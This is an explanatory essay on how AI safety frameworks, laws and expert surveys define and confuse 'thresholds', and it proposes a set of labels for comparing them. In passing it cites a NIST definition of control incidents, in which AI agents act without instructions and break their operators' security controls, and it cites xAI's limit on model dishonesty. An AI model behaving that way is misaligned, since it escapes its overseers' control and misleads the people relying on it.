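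The Institute's entry for xAI could mislead people more seriously. It credits the company with quantitative thresholds, which readers might take as putting a number on something Anthropic had left in words. xAI's model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The first figure mostly shows how well the safeguards work, and the second describes behaviour. A model that answers only 1 restricted question in 25 would meet the first threshold but might still be able to explain how to make a weapon. A model that answers all of them would fail it, even if its answers were useless.

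Legislators mix the senses too. A summary of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Trahan uses "thresholds" for the levels of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the act. The next paragraph says developers must publish "catastrophic-risk thresholds", which is another name for capability thresholds.

Even the verb "meet" is ambiguous. When Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, this was a warning. Three weeks later, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory "safety thresholds" for companies to meet before advancing their models further. A headline that a company had "met its AI safety threshold" could therefore mean either that its model was dangerous or that the model was ready for release.

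Careful writers also define "risk threshold" differently. In the OECD and GovAI survey, a risk threshold combined the probability and severity of harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) defines it as a quantitative level of unacceptable risk, "such as the likelihood or severity of an outcome". Severity alone is enough under the Forum's definition, so California's figure of 50 deaths could be a risk threshold there, but it would not be one in the survey.

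None of these cases is known to have changed a decision about a model. They have caused problems for people outside the companies, who may compare the wrong things or think that a company has promised more than it has.

### The expert survey of 2024

Schuett and colleagues invited 268 people from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it to take the survey. Of these 379 people, 166 (43.8 percent) responded between mid-September and mid-October 2024. They rated 98 statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The team also ran a public consultation between August and October to collect views the experts might have missed.

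| Subject | What participants generally agreed on | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Types of threshold | There should be several types, each with its own purpose and measure | How many tiers each type should have |
| Training compute | Nobody should use it alone to decide that a system's risk is unacceptable | What role it should have, since it is easy to measure and check but also easy to game and quick to go out of date |
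| Who sets thresholds | Several groups together, rather than companies or governments alone | How to divide the work |
| Reasons | Whoever sets a threshold should justify it | What counts as a good justification |
| Crossing a threshold | The company should tell the public and key stakeholders | What else the company should do |

These answers are a strong argument against using one threshold for everything. They are compatible with one set of definitions, which people need more when they have several types of threshold to tell apart.

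Participants generally wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify, governments can enforce and developers can justify. They wanted thresholds to last as the technology changes and to allow for uncertainty. The survey also asked whether thresholds should be internationally harmonised, quantitative and easy to communicate, but the paper's list of agreed qualities includes none of these. The experts supported harmonisation less clearly than verification, but they didn't necessarily oppose it.

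The results have several weaknesses. All the questions were optional, and the number of answers fell from about 160 on the first to about 113 on the last. Between 126 and 128 people, roughly a third of those invited, rated the statements about who should set thresholds. Schuett and colleagues also never asked directly whether thresholds are a good tool, and they acknowledge that this omission may have suggested to participants that thresholds are desirable. Some participants questioned thresholds anyway. The experts answered before the EU finished its Code, before any of the American state laws passed and before the incidents of 2026, so their views may have changed.

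### The case for one standard

A common standard would make companies easier to compare. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes seven criteria and 21 indicators that governments, researchers and campaigners could use to grade companies from A to F. Graders can apply such a rubric to frameworks that use different terms, but they first have to translate each framework's terms, which the Future of Life Institute found difficult.

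A shared vocabulary would also make it easier for governments to add up risks across companies. Suppose three companies each report a "1 percent risk" of a disaster. The first means its total risk for the year. The second means the risk from each model, and it releases four models a year. The third means the chance that a given attack succeeds, and it expects 20 attacks a year. A regulator who added the three figures would get 3 percent. But there are 1 + 4 + 20 = 25 chances of disaster, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 percent.

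Auditors also need shared definitions because they may have an incentive to be lenient with the companies they audit. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). If a company writes its own definition of "sufficient" safeguards, an auditor who hopes to be hired again can interpret it generously without breaking any rule. A second auditor could challenge that interpretation much more easily if both had to use the same definition.

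In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues warn that separate initiatives may duplicate one another and create "confusion or divergence over what should be applied in which contexts". They sort the unsolved problems into three groups: questions on which scientists disagree, AI practices that conflict with established risk management, and accepted methods that companies fail to apply. A common vocabulary would help most with the conflicts between AI practices and risk management, but it would do little to settle scientific questions, such as how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory.

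Ziosi and colleagues faced one of these conflicts. ISO's general standard uses the term "risk treatment", which includes transferring or accepting a risk. They chose "risk mitigation" instead, to cover only measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. The difference matters because a developer that insured itself against lawsuits over a pandemic would have treated its own risk without changing anyone else's chance of catching the disease.

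They also follow ISO's order of work, in which an organisation sets its criteria, analyses likelihood and severity, and then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If "threshold" can mean either the criterion or the decision, a company may appear to have fixed a limit in advance when it chose one after seeing the results. OpenAI's framework lets staff decide, when they plan a release, how well safeguards must perform, so outsiders have reason to ask whether the limit or the results came first.

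### A federal hazard scale

The most ambitious proposal for a common standard is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short document that names no author or issuing organisation. It says AI has "no common measuring stick". It proposes that the US standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies together set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would then check the safeguards.

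The argument for this order is that everything else depends on the scale. Without it, regulators have nothing to require, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts have more trouble deciding who is liable.

The proposal has two models, which sort different things. The Department of Energy puts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories by how far damage from an uncontained release could spread, judged mainly from the amount of radioactive material on site. A biosafety level is a set of laboratory practices and equipment. Biologists classify the pathogens themselves into "risk groups", and a pathogen's risk group can differ from the biosafety level at which laboratories handle it. HIV is in risk group 3, for example, but hospital laboratories routinely test patients' blood for it at biosafety level 2.

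An AI scale could follow either approach. Level 3 could mean "a model that could do this much damage" or "a model under these protections". Anthropic already has separate labels, CB-1 for an ability and ASL-3 for the protections it calls for. The proposal's levels would describe hazards, but the proposal also promises stronger protections for "riskier" models, and "riskier" could be read as taking existing safeguards into account. If examiners moved a model down the scale because of its safeguards, they might then conclude that it no longer needed them.

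AI examiners also have nothing to measure that is comparable to the nuclear material inspectors can weigh at a site, so the six-month deadline is optimistic. Six months might be enough to agree on definitions and a first list of tests, but probably not to show that the levels correspond to real differences in danger.

### The case against

The simplest objection to a single vocabulary is that different decisions need different measures. A legislator can use training compute to determine which companies a law will cover, but an engineer can't use it to see whether a model's filters work. A standard that required both to use the same measure would serve one of them badly. But the objection doesn't apply to a standard that defines each measure separately and requires people to say which one they are using.

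Setting standards too early is a more serious worry. In a critique of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the framework's most important requirements, including comparable reports and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Nobody has settled how to measure loss of control or AI systems' contribution to their own development, and there is no established profession of certified assessors. The Institute expects the methods and the profession to take several years to build.

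Some evidence already supports this concern. ISO and its partner organisation, the IEC, published their main standards for managing AI risk in 2023. Ziosi and colleagues write that these mostly address narrow AI systems, such as a program built only to screen loan applications, and were largely developed before general-purpose models emerged. A definition of "intended use" written for such a program would have been little help to the developer of a chatbot with millions of uses.

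Regular revision would reduce the problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to set binding standards for companies' frameworks and to develop those standards in cycles, drawing on industry practice, its own technical analysis and independent experts. Fixing definitions early is also safer than fixing limits early. If a regulator defines a risk threshold as a probability of a given harm over a given period, it can still change the probability later.

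The third objection is that the parties disagree about values as well as words. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control", while Amodei thinks that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. Even if they agreed on a test for whether people can control a system, Casar would presumably ban every model that failed it, while Amodei would slow development and let companies try to fix the problem. With a shared definition, they could at least see that they disagree about what to do when a model fails the test.

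There is a similar dispute about who should choose the limits. The experts surveyed in 2024 did not want companies or governments to set thresholds alone. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and dozens of other signatories asked Senate leaders to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory standards. The two positions are compatible if companies advise and the government decides, but agreeing on terms would not settle how much weight that advice should have.

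### Who benefits from vague wording

Vague wording is useful to nearly everyone who negotiates over AI. Companies can interpret a threshold after they have seen a model's test results. Politicians can pass a law without agreeing on how imminent a danger must be. Campaigners for "red lines" can win support from people who want a ban and from people who would be satisfied with better safeguards. The companies at the Seoul summit might not have signed a text that required them all to use the same measure.

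That does not prove that anyone is vague on purpose. Anthropic admitted in its 2025 policy that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", and much of the evidence on AI risk justifies that uncertainty. Companies also have a legitimate reason to withhold some details they do know, because publishing them could help an attacker. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic keeps a list of weapons-related capabilities that worry it and shares the list only with selected organisations. Meta withholds its breakdown of how attackers could carry out its threat scenarios.

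But security concerns justify only some of the vagueness. An attacker would learn nothing useful from knowing whether a company tests its models with filters on or off, or whether crossing a threshold stops a release or only adds safeguards, so security is a poor reason to leave these points unclear in public. A company that also leaves them unclear in its confidential reports to the EU's AI Office probably either hasn't decided or doesn't want to commit itself.

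### Standards under way

Existing standards supply many of the basic terms. Ziosi and colleagues point to a free ISO vocabulary for risk management and an ISO/IEC glossary for AI, both from 2022. These are older than the first company safety framework, so neither reflects how developers now use "capability threshold".

In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act, including one on risk management. The request concerned high-risk uses, such as recruitment, so the standards may not help the providers of general-purpose models who have to define tiers under the Code.

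American agencies have started by defining incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, NIST and two security agencies published a voluntary guide in October 2026 that defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instructions and breaks its operator's rules or security controls. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October would give NIST the larger task of writing risk-based standards for AI that could cause catastrophic harm, with independent audits before release, MeriTalk reports. She is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could chair it from January, since her party won the Senate.

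In November, the expert panel that Governor Newsom convened recommended that California set its own safety standards, with reference to national and international ones. As long as the national and international standards contain little about thresholds, California would have to write its own definitions. Other states might copy them, as they copied its definition of catastrophic risk.

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, is taking comments until 21 December on a draft scale that rates ways around models' safeguards from "low" to "critical". If companies adopt the scale, "critical" will have one more meaning.

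### Four labels instead of one vocabulary

A more modest remedy would let everyone keep their own terms but require them to state four things about each threshold: the measure, the unit, whether it applies before or after safeguards, and what happens when a model or company reaches it. The table applies this approach to some of the thresholds that have caused confusion.

| Threshold | Measure | Unit | Before or after safeguards | What follows |
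|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CBRN-3 (2025) | Help for people with basic technical backgrounds | A level described in words | Before | ASL-3 protections |
| xAI's limit for biology and chemistry (2025) | Restricted questions the model answers | Share of questions, below 1 in 20 | After | No particular safeguard, according to the Future of Life Institute |
| FRONTIER Act's "catastrophic-risk thresholds" | Dangerous capabilities | Each developer chooses | Each developer chooses | Whatever the developer's own framework requires |
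| Amodei's "safety thresholds", as Common Dreams reports them | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The company may advance its models further |

The last column would have prevented the misreading of Anthropic's thresholds, because it shows that reaching CBRN-3 leads to more protections. A reader who saw the first two rows together would not treat xAI's figure as a more precise version of Anthropic's level. The labels also expose gaps, since xAI's number had no clear consequence and Amodei's proposal, at least as reported, doesn't say what would be measured.

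The label "before safeguards" is ambiguous because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and those refusals remain when testers switch off the filters, so a company should list which safeguards were active. Where time matters, the unit should also include a period, so that readers don't confuse a yearly risk with the risk from a single attack.

The labels also leave out the baseline, which differs between OpenAI and Anthropic, so a model could cross one threshold but not another that has the same four labels. Adding the baseline as a fifth label would fix this and take little work.

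Even if people use the same label for a threshold, they may apply it differently. Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* argues that different observers need to measure and interpret Anthropic's indicators consistently. Companies could test this by giving several independent assessors the same evidence about a model. If ten assessors split evenly over whether the model had reached Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, the definition would need more work.

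Companies could add the five labels to their frameworks without waiting for a standards committee or revealing dangerous details. Regulators could also ask for the labels now, because the AI Office already receives signatories' complete frameworks and California requires large developers to describe their thresholds.
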